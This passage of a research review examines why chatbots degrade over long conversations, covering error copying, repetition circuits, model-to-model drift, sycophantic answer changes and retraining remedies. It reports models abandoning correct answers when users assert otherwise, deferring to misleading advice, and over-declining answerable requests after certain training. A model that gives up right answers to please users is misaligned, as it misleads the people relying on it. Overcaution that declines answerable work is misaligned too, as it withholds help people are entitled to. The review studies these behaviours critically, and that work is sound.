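Mistakes in a history can harm a model's later answers even when the model doesn't copy them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each message, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Each answer was scored against the model's own previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. If the model's last total was 40 and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as correct, even if the last total should have been 45.

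The models still made more mistakes as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured the models' accuracy at the hundredth exchange. The histories were equally long, so length couldn't explain differences in accuracy. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were.

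Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, were almost perfect after 100 exchanges with a correct history, but their accuracy fell when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

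Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or because the history left out their earlier reasoning. Their new reasoning did not refer back to the old totals. Keeping only the most recent exchanges in the input helped Gemma3 12B, which has no such reasoning mode. That works for a running total, where the last answer contains everything the model needs, but it could delete an important requirement from an ordinary chat.

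Reasoning doesn't protect models in every kind of conversation. The reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' experiment lost as much performance as the others, and Huang and colleagues found context pollution in GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on. A model can recalculate a total from the numbers it has, but an earlier assumption about what the user wants may be harder for it to detect.

A test on a more practical task had mixed results. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models when the history contained their own replies and when it contained the correct ones. Using the correct replies did not significantly improve the average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the correct answer. With one overly detailed prompt, models given their own replies drifted from the correct answers within ten exchanges and never recovered, while those given the correct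 replies stayed steady for all 36. A simpler count of shared words improved for all nine models with the correct history, but this could be because they copied its wording. Ratings by a model acting as judge fell slightly.

### Circuits that copy earlier text

Researchers have identified some of the parts of a model that copy text. A language model contains many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If a conversation contains "heavy curtains" and the model has just written "heavy", an induction head makes "curtains" more likely to come next.

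Researchers can increase or reduce a model's repetition by changing its internal activity. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identified internal features, or patterns of activity, linked to repetition in three models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. Activating these features made the models repeat themselves more, while activating the same number of ordinary features had no significant effect.

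Identical loops can have different mechanisms. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia, a family of small base models, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts. The models always chose the most probable next token, and 82% of the texts led to a loop. The researchers then showed a model the same looping sequence twice, which made it continue the loop by copying.

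The output was the same in both cases, but the model produced it differently. After the human-written text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's confidence was high from the first repetition, and many attention heads favored continuing the loop. When it copied a sequence from the prompt, its confidence started low and rose with each repetition, and a few heads opposed the loop. Two heads were active in both cases. Mahaut and Franzon measured which token each head favored but didn't switch heads off, so their analysis doesn't prove that any particular head causes a loop.

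The role of induction heads is less settled. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons linked to repetition were concentrated in the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but found no strong match in a Pythia model or a Llama model. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads dominate the prediction and outweigh the other heads. This would explain why a loop is hard to leave once it has started.

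Training data may affect how easily a model falls into a loop, but other factors must too. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same text. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added its most probable next token, reading only the last two. Pythia-410M ended up repeating a single token forever in 44 of the 96 runs. Mamba-370M, which has a different design, did so in only one. Vera Zúñiga warns that as few as nine tokens of prompt can change such results, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot that reads a whole conversation.

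Copying circuits are therefore a good explanation for loops of identical words in base models, but only a possible one for repetition in chat. A head that copies "heavy curtains" could help a chatbot repeat a recommendation in the same words. It wouldn't obviously explain tactic stickiness, since advice to take a walk may share no words with advice to talk to a manager. When Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B for signs that an earlier reply was affecting the final answer, the signs differed by task, and none worked for every task.

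### Two models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, no user adds new information. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B took turns continuing a text. Each conversation began with one sentence from a source such as a novel, a news article or Wikipedia, and each model then wrote 25 times. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models began to repeat themselves and each other. One conversation that started with train stations at night turned into a list of places in town, with nearly identical sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy."

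Both were base models without any instructions, so neither had learned to hold a conversation. Each output was limited to 50 tokens, which often cut it off mid-sentence. Each model read only the other's last output, so once one had produced 50 tokens of repetition, the other had no other text to work from. A chatbot normally has the whole conversation, including the user's original request. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs might change the pattern, and they didn't test whether removing the repeated text would let the models escape the loop.

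Instruction-tuned models can drift into a recognizable style without repeating the same words. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of chatbots discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, their replies started out similar to other models' replies and gradually became distinctive. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. The results were similar without the instructions to argue for or against a position.

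The drift also depended on the partner. When two different models talked, their last replies were on average 23.6% closer in meaning and style than when each had talked to a copy of itself. Models paired with Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, and several other models made their partners more flattering. How a model writes therefore depends partly on the text in its context, including text another speaker wrote.

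The most extreme case that Ko and Geiping describe comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's enthusiasm with slightly more enthusiasm. Ko and Geiping consider the behavior poorly understood. Because they did not edit the conversation histories in their own experiment, they can't separate the effect of earlier replies from a style that each model would have adopted anyway.

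## How models respond when told they are wrong

Huang and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier replies can override a user's correction, but chatbots also make the opposite mistake of giving up a right answer because a user objects. The best response depends partly on the objection. Suppose a chatbot has recommended heavy curtains to the woman kept awake by street noise. She could write "Try again," which shows only that she isn't satisfied. She could press the chatbot without giving a reason, as in "Are you sure? I think earplugs would be better." Or she could give a reason for disagreeing, as she did about the air vent.

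Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model changes its answer or stance after a challenge. A flip rate alone can't show whether a model updates well, because it includes both improvements and mistakes.

| First answer | Model changes it | Model keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Good, if the new answer is right | Bad: the error remains |
| Right | Bad: the model loses a right answer | Good |

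Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get half of them right and then face an objection to every answer. One corrects all its mistakes and keeps its right answers, while the other keeps its mistakes and replaces all its right answers with wrong ones. Both have a flip rate of 50%, but the first finishes with 100 right answers and the second with none.

The reason a model changes its answer also matters. A model that drops a wrong answer only because the user insists would probably have dropped a right one too. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view only because the user holds it. To detect it, researchers have to challenge both right and wrong answers and count the changes in each group separately. Many experiments challenge only one of the two.

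### Repeated answers after "try again"

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with checkable answers, using single-turn reinforcement learning, which allows one attempt at each problem. They then gave the trained model up to five attempts at each problem, asking it to try again after every wrong answer. In nearly 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer five times.

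One of the problems assigns numbers to letters in a repeating pattern, with one number missing, and gives the total for the word "numeric". After single-turn training, the model repeated the same mistaken derivation in every attempt, assuming that the word's seven letters matched the first seven numbers in the pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the model tried several values and worked out that the pattern repeats every eight letters, but it didn't solve the problem either.

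Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of publicly available models, one from before single-turn reinforcement learning and one from after. They measured the share of a model's answers to each problem that did not repeat an earlier one. In every pair, the share was lower after the training.

| Model | Training algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
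| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller models repeated themselves a lot even before this training, so reinforcement learning increased existing repetition. The "before" models in the table are base models, which may vary their answers partly because they stick less closely to the task. The pairs also differ in size and algorithm, so they can't show which algorithm does the most harm.

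### The chance of drawing the same answer twice

Liu and colleagues explain the repetition with the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution match. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. The three openings in the example of typicality bias have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. After training sharpens the probabilities to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, it rises to about 0.64. The same calculation applies to two attempts at one problem.

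The paper proves a lower bound:

collision probability ≥ exp(−H)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. In the example, the bound is 0.36 before sharpening and 0.52 after, so repetition has to become more common as entropy falls. An appendix gives a supposedly tighter formula, but it works out to one divided by the number of possible answers, whatever their probabilities, so it is correct only if all answers are equally likely.

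The bound applies to repeated attempts only if the model ignores the feedback and draws every answer from the same distribution, an assumption Liu and colleagues state. A real model also processes its earlier answer, which may encourage copying, and the request to try again, which should discourage it. With independent draws, a model would need to give one wrong answer a probability of about 93% to produce it five times in a row 70% of the time. Heavy training could make an answer that likely, but copying could also explain the repetition. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing five attempts in one conversation with five attempts in separate conversations.

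A narrow distribution is desirable when the most probable answer is right, and is a problem only when the model must give a different answer. This training used checkable answers, so the result is not evidence that RLHF makes chatbots repeat themselves.

### Training on several attempts

The remedy in the same paper is to train the model on several attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, the training program adds "Try Again" to the conversation and the model answers again, usually up to five times. A right answer earns less reward the later it comes. In one version, each extra attempt halves it. The program can also subtract a penalty for repetition:

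penalty = λ · (1 − different answers / attempts)

The constant λ sets its strength. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ, and five different ones cost nothing.

Liu and colleagues report that multi-turn training raised success within five attempts by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. Both kinds of training used only math problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five attempts.

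| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After single-turn training | After multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems like those in training | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Questions about theorems | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 7.8 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |

Four other models, with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, scored 5.5 to 10.9 points higher on the math problems than they did with single-turn training. The messages themselves seem to have helped, because training with them gave a peak success rate more than 8% higher than training with blank messages.

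Single-turn training lowered the MMLU score from 75.2 to 66.8, which fits the idea that it makes a model repeat itself. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer is certain to find the right one within five attempts. Much of the gain from multi-turn training could therefore come from eliminating options, with no improvement in reasoning.

With this method, a conversation ends as soon as the model gives the right answer, so right answers are never challenged in training or testing. Changing the answer is therefore always the correct response to "try again". In ordinary chats, a model trained this way might be too ready to drop a right answer when a user expresses doubt.

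### Feedback that nearly gives the answer

A model might repeat itself after "try again" simply because the message contains no help. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with detailed feedback. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, had up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini explained their mistakes, using the correct answer and a worked solution if there was one. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it.

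The explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on AIME, a set of 30 competition math problems, to 73.3%, which was 26.7 points higher than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Each model's estimated ceiling is the accuracy it would reach if it made full use of all the good feedback. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15% to 25% below that ceiling on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on graduate-level science questions.

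Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the causes of Claude's remaining failures. On four tests, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample.

The paper calls these failures "feedback resistance", but the category can also include a model that tries to follow the feedback and can't. In one test, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none got more than 20% right after ten attempts. A model that can't do the arithmetic will fail even if it accepts the feedback. Multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance because the model can simply choose another option. The models often kept choosing the same one or two options for several rounds even though the feedback had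 shown these were wrong.

The researchers tested several possible causes and found no support for any of them. Models were not clearly worse at correcting answers they had given with high confidence, or answers about well-known subjects. They didn't resist correction noticeably more on problems that needed more steps of reasoning, and different models got stuck on different questions. The abstract says these tests rule out overconfidence and familiarity, but that is too strong, because the confidence measure averages the probabilities of all the words in the first response, many of which have little to do with the final answer.

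Raising the temperature after each failure helped little. A better method generated 25 answers, discarded any the model had already tried and picked one of the rest, but it still didn't reach the ceiling. This method also requires knowing that the earlier answers were wrong. All the failed attempts stayed in the model's input, so context pollution could be part of the cause. Giving the same feedback without the failed attempts would test that.

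### Disagreement with and without reasons

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and other academic subjects. Each challenge was a different answer to the same question, taken from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the challenge was right in the rest.

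| Challenge | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to assess answer C | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| A short remark on where the arguments differ | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| An argument with half of its sentences missing | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| A full argument | 45.2% | 66.4% |
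| Both full answers side by side, in a new request | 31.1% | 55.7% |

The models corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones under every kind of challenge, so they did not simply obey. But when the user wrote "The answer should be C," they usually changed their answer whether it was right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B did so almost equally often in both cases, giving up 97.5% of its right answers and correcting 97.8% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 was more selective, giving up 46.6% of its right answers and correcting 82.1% of its wrong ones. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and suggested another answer, GPT-4.1 gave up 10.2% of its right answers but corrected only 33.1% of its wrong ones.

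Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual, assertive wording can persuade a model more than a full argument does. The chatbot may instead be complying without being persuaded, since "The answer should be C" resembles an instruction. Only the more formal challenges include a request to consider the model's earlier analysis, so the two kinds of challenge differ in more than tone.

Among the neutrally worded challenges, those with more reasoning led to more changes, both good and bad. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When a separate model scored 319 pairs of arguments, successful challenges scored slightly higher on average than the original arguments, while failed ones scored lower.

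Seven of the eight models were more likely to accept a full argument from a user than to prefer the same argument in a side-by-side comparison. The comparison was also the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a gap of 24.6 points. The paper describes this gap as a net gain in accuracy, but about half of the original answers were right, so accuracy would rise by only about 12 points.

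The balance of right and wrong answers matters even more in everyday use. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a user disputes every answer with "The answer should be" and another option. At the average rates in the table, the model would change 68 right answers to wrong ones and correct 9 wrong ones, leaving 31 right answers. Real users presumably object more often when the chatbot is wrong, so accuracy would fall less.

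Models can also follow bad advice that they could check. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave models navigation tasks on small grids. Success rates averaged 78.8% with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. In a further test with the full map visible, misleading advice lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by 13.5 percentage points compared with no advice. The models had not chosen a route before receiving the advice, so this shows deference rather than a change of mind.

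### Arguments for a wrong answer

When a user argues against a model's answer, the model may respond to the user's disagreement instead of to the argument. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to remove this social pressure. They had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options in MMLU questions. Each model then answered the questions in a new session. When it answered correctly, they showed it the argument it had written for a wrong option, with a neutral introduction and no mention of a user's opinion.

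In another condition, the introduction also included a claim that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session. The figures below are the percentages of right answers that each model gave up.

| Model | Argument with no named author | Argument labeled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
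| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

The newer and larger models kept their answers much more often, even with their reasoning modes turned off. But the experiment covers only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a good argument could correct a wrong answer. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the question again.

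The length of the argument made little difference on average, with flip rates of 48.4% for one sentence and 50.2% for ten. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and Khashabi's finding that more reasoning is more persuasive, since some of their challenges contained no reasoning. The subject of the question mattered far more. Models gave up 20.9% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes, where a reasonable case for another option may be easier to make.

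For a harder test, the researchers chose the argument that had flipped the most models on each question. These arguments raised Qwen3.5 9B's flip rate from 45.8% to 69.4%. GPT-5.1's flip rate rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, which could be due to chance.

### Ten rounds of rebuttal

Users can also keep objecting for several turns. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had two copies of Qwen3 235B argue for ten rounds. One copy defended a position on a topic such as biofuel, and the other disagreed every time. The defender's instructions allowed it to maintain or reconsider its position. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the defender's replies still supported the original position.

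The odds that the defender had changed sides rose by about 65% with each round. Giving the defender a description of its opponent's age, education and personality made no clear difference, but the odds were more than twice as high when the opponent based its rebuttals on invented personal experience as when it used ordinary rebuttals.

The debate topics have no agreed right answers, so nobody can say which of these changes were good or bad. A person who had heard ten reasonable objections might change sides too. In a second test, the defender supported a user's long-term goal while its opponent argued for an immediate preference that would undermine that goal. The defender again gave in more often as the rounds went on, and rebuttals based on personal experience had an even larger effect. Giving in here is closer to a harmful change, although a real user could have good reasons to revise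 a goal.

Because one model wrote both sides, it might have been unusually likely to accept its opponent's arguments. Nikeghbal and colleagues' results make this less of a concern, since the models they tested were on average about as likely to accept another model's argument as their own. Still, Kelley and Riedl ran the ten-round test on only one model, and others may concede after more or fewer rounds.

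### Judges who read a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how people and models revise a judgment after reading arguments on both sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge chose a claim before and after reading the debate.

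| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Only the changes for people and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title is not a like-for-like comparison, because the people began below the 50% expected from guessing and so had many errors to correct. The models in the table began with few errors and had many right answers that could change to wrong ones.

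These judges read a dispute between others, and nobody objected to their own answers. The paper's group discussions come closer to a challenge, because judges in the minority read arguments from others who disagreed with them. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of several different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed groups updated much better, but Carro and colleagues also gave their members different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

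The researchers had also instructed each judge in the discussions to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. A judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following its instructions, so these figures may not reflect how a chatbot would treat its own answer.

### How one model can be both stubborn and sycophantic

Three Llama models were tested in both Jiang and colleagues' experiment and Kim and Khashabi's. They fell short of their ceilings after ten rounds of detailed feedback, yet abandoned 87% to 98% of their correct answers when a user wrote "The answer should be" and a letter. One difference is that this message supplied a new answer, while the detailed feedback did not reveal the correct one. That could explain why the same model is hard to correct in one setting and easy to mislead in the other, but neither experiment varied this factor alone.

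Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found opposing tendencies within a single task. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received a second message with another model's answer and accuracy, and chose again. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. They either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

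Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change it, although that answer gave it no new information.

At the same time, contradiction affected the model too strongly. Suppose it is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to:

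(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should keep its answer. But with the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and the model would switch to A. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually caused Gemma to change its answer when its initial confidence was below 77%.

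When the first answer was visible, the model reacted to objections about twice as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, but seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. In the same example, these averages would leave the model about 67% confident in B, so it would keep its answer. The model's earlier answer is also visible in an ordinary chat, so the two tendencies work against each other there. A strong enough objection can still change the model's answer, especially if the model was unsure at first.

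Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the stubbornness. One was that the model simply copies its earlier answer, in which case it should also copy a wrong answer that the researchers put in its place. In an easy task about even numbers, it rejected such answers 74.5% of the time and changed its own right answers only 8.8% of the time. Another was that text in the conversation has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. But the stubbornness remained when the prompt also contained the information needed to answer the question, a list of invented cities and their latitudes.

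The results supported the third explanation. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden. Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer therefore depends on the answer appearing to be its own. Nikeghbal and colleagues similarly found that an argument for a wrong option was more persuasive if the prompt said the model had written it. A model that gives extra weight to its own text can thus keep an answer or abandon it, depending on which answer that text supports. Kumaran and colleagues call this a drive for self-consistency, but that term doesn't explain how training produces it.

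Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence affected how readily Gemma changed its answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between confidence and later success. The two results are compatible because a model can switch answers readily and still not reach the right one. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence in a specific option and whether it switched, while Jiang and colleagues averaged confidence over a whole response and measured whether the final answer was right.

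The overreaction to contradiction has no tested explanation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught models to defer, and Nikeghbal and colleagues cite earlier arguments that human preference data can reward agreement. But a general tendency to agree would not predict that Gemma overreacted only to disagreement, while advice that supported its answer moved its confidence by about the right amount. The advice also came from another model, not from the user. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. Running the same test on copies of one model from before and after RLHF would show whether preference training creates the overreaction or only strengthens it.

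## Retraining as a test of the explanations

Researchers can also change how a model is trained and see whether a fault goes away. Some changes give better evidence of the cause than others. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model identically, except that only one goes through RLHF. If only that copy opens its replies with "Great question!", RLHF caused the habit in that model. Training a finished chatbot with a penalty for the phrase is less informative, because the penalty can suppress the phrase whatever caused it.

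Most remedies researchers have tried, including MINT and training with "try again", are additions like this penalty. A successful addition can still show whether a model already had an ability it wasn't using. This is harder to infer when a remedy changes several things at once, as the mediator did by clarifying the user's request and removing the model's earlier replies.

### Training a model to match its own single-message answers

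In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) retrained models that could solve a math problem from a single message but often failed when the same information arrived in pieces. They began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. While information is missing, the assistant in these examples says so, and in later replies it asks for a particular missing fact. GPT-4o-mini worded these replies in many ways so that the model being trained wouldn't memorize one phrase. The final reply is usually a correct solution that the model being trained had written when given all the pieces at once.

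After this stage, the model tended to keep waiting even when it had all the information. The next stage trains its final answers as follows:

1. The original model reads all the pieces in one message and writes a solution.
2. The model in training receives the pieces one at a time and writes its own replies along the way.
3. Both models process the solution from step 1. At each token, they assign probabilities to what comes next, the original after reading the single message and the other after reading the conversation.
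4. The training program adjusts the model in training to bring its probabilities closer to the original's.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, suppose the original model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1. The model in training, which has already answered "3 hours", gives "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.7. The divergence is about 0.21. If training raises the probability of "5" to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

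Chen and colleagues tested five models on the 103 math problems from the original experiment, running each problem ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All pieces in one message: before | After | One piece at a time: before | After | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
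| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The smallest model lost 7.6 points when it received all the pieces at once, which the researchers attribute to its limited capacity. The other models' scores in that condition changed by at most 4.4 points.

These results suggest that the problem was mainly behavioral. No model became clearly better at solving problems from a single message, so better arithmetic can't explain the gains. Each model also learned to match probabilities from its own original version. Each model could already solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong in conversation.

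Retraining changed several behaviors at once, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning to wait raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6, and a second stage, matching the single-message answers, raised it to 71.7. When the second stage used prewritten replies instead of the model's own, the score reached only 60.0. The original model also failed to attempt an answer after the last piece in 22.2% of conversations, compared with 3.3% after training. Answering more often at the end could therefore account for up to 19 points of the 27-point gain.

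Prompting alone was unreliable. An instruction to wait for every necessary value raised Phi-4's score from 61.2 to 67.9 and OLMo's from 54.4 to 61.3, but it lowered the other three models' scores. When GPT-4o-mini decided at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, all five did worse. Prompts had worked better at reducing "not X but Y" and repeated tactics, perhaps because a model can follow those instructions without judging whether anything is missing.

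The training also seemed to help with other tasks. After further fine-tuning on at most 201 examples per task, scores on requests given in pieces rose from 25–40 to 51–82 for database queries and from 28–45 to 66–89 for software commands. But the extra examples also taught the required answer format. Phi-4 scored 89.0 on software commands when the request came in pieces, well above the 67.3 it had originally scored with all the pieces in one message, so some of the gain came from better formatting.

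The simulated users never changed their goals. In an additional test on 20 problems, they gave false values and corrected them later. Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.5% correctly, compared with 71.0% when the users made no mistakes.

### Different explanations, similar improvements

Other researchers have reduced the same loss with training based on different explanations. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the model's earlier replies. It trains the model's replies to resemble what a copy of the model would be likely to write if it couldn't read its earlier ones. For the final answer, the copy also reads a complete statement of the task. This training raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on four tasks from 52.8 to 66.1.

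They also tested the explanation by deleting the untrained model's earlier replies from recorded conversations and having it answer the last message again. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on software commands and from 60.2% to 78.0% on math, but by only about five points on database queries and Python code. This test is better evidence for context pollution than the success of the training, because training without the part that targets the intermediate replies still raised the average score to 61.6 and produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

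Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models stick to their previous reasoning whether or not it is sound. In their view, teaching a model to wait or ask questions treats only a symptom, because a user may supply a wrong fact and correct it after the model has answered. They train the model with rewards for correct final answers and for answers to which the original model would assign a high probability if it had all the information in one message.

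With this training, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on math problems given in pieces rose from 63.8% to 85.7%, and its accuracy after corrections rose from 66.9% to 82.2%. But rewarding only correct answers in the same conversations raised these accuracies to 80.3% and 83.6%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the reward designed to overcome inertia.

A more controlled test concerns premature answers. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 1.7B by rewarding it for answering correctly when it had all the necessary information and for declining to answer when some was missing. They varied only the share of training conversations with missing information.

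| Share with missing pieces | Multi-turn score as a share of the single-message score | Unanswerable requests the model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Without a reward for declining, the model answered unanswerable requests even more readily than before. Adding a small share of such requests improved both results, which suggests that premature answers cause some of the harm. With too many, the model learned to decline almost everything.

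*ICPO* (2026) attributes some of the loss to standard reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and finds that this training makes models overconfident when a request is vague. It reports that retraining with a different method improved performance in multi-turn conversation by an average of 75%. Rewards for correct answers can't be the whole problem, though, because they helped in both preceding experiments when the training used multi-turn conversations.

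A model trained to wait before answering makes fewer wrong guesses, so its history contains fewer errors to copy. An improvement after this training fits both explanations, premature answering and context pollution.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

CollabLLM tests whether rewards for single replies discourage chatbots from asking useful questions. To score a reply, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation several times. The reply's reward is the average score of these conversations:

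reward = average of (task success + rated interactivity − length penalty)

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B immediately writes one that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM, a retrained version of the same model, first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored the code higher, while the reward based on later turns was much higher for the question.

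The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM rated most interactive on all three tasks. Another version scored higher on document writing (38.5) and programming (14.0%) but lower on math (13.0%). Document scores measure overlap with a target article.

| Task | Original | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
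| Programming: programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The 18.5% improvement that the paper highlights is relative to the best baseline, and the absolute gains over the prompted model in the table are only 1.8 to 4 points. For document writing, Wu and colleagues also trained models with the same reward components but no simulated future turns. These models did worse, so simulating future turns contributed to the gain.

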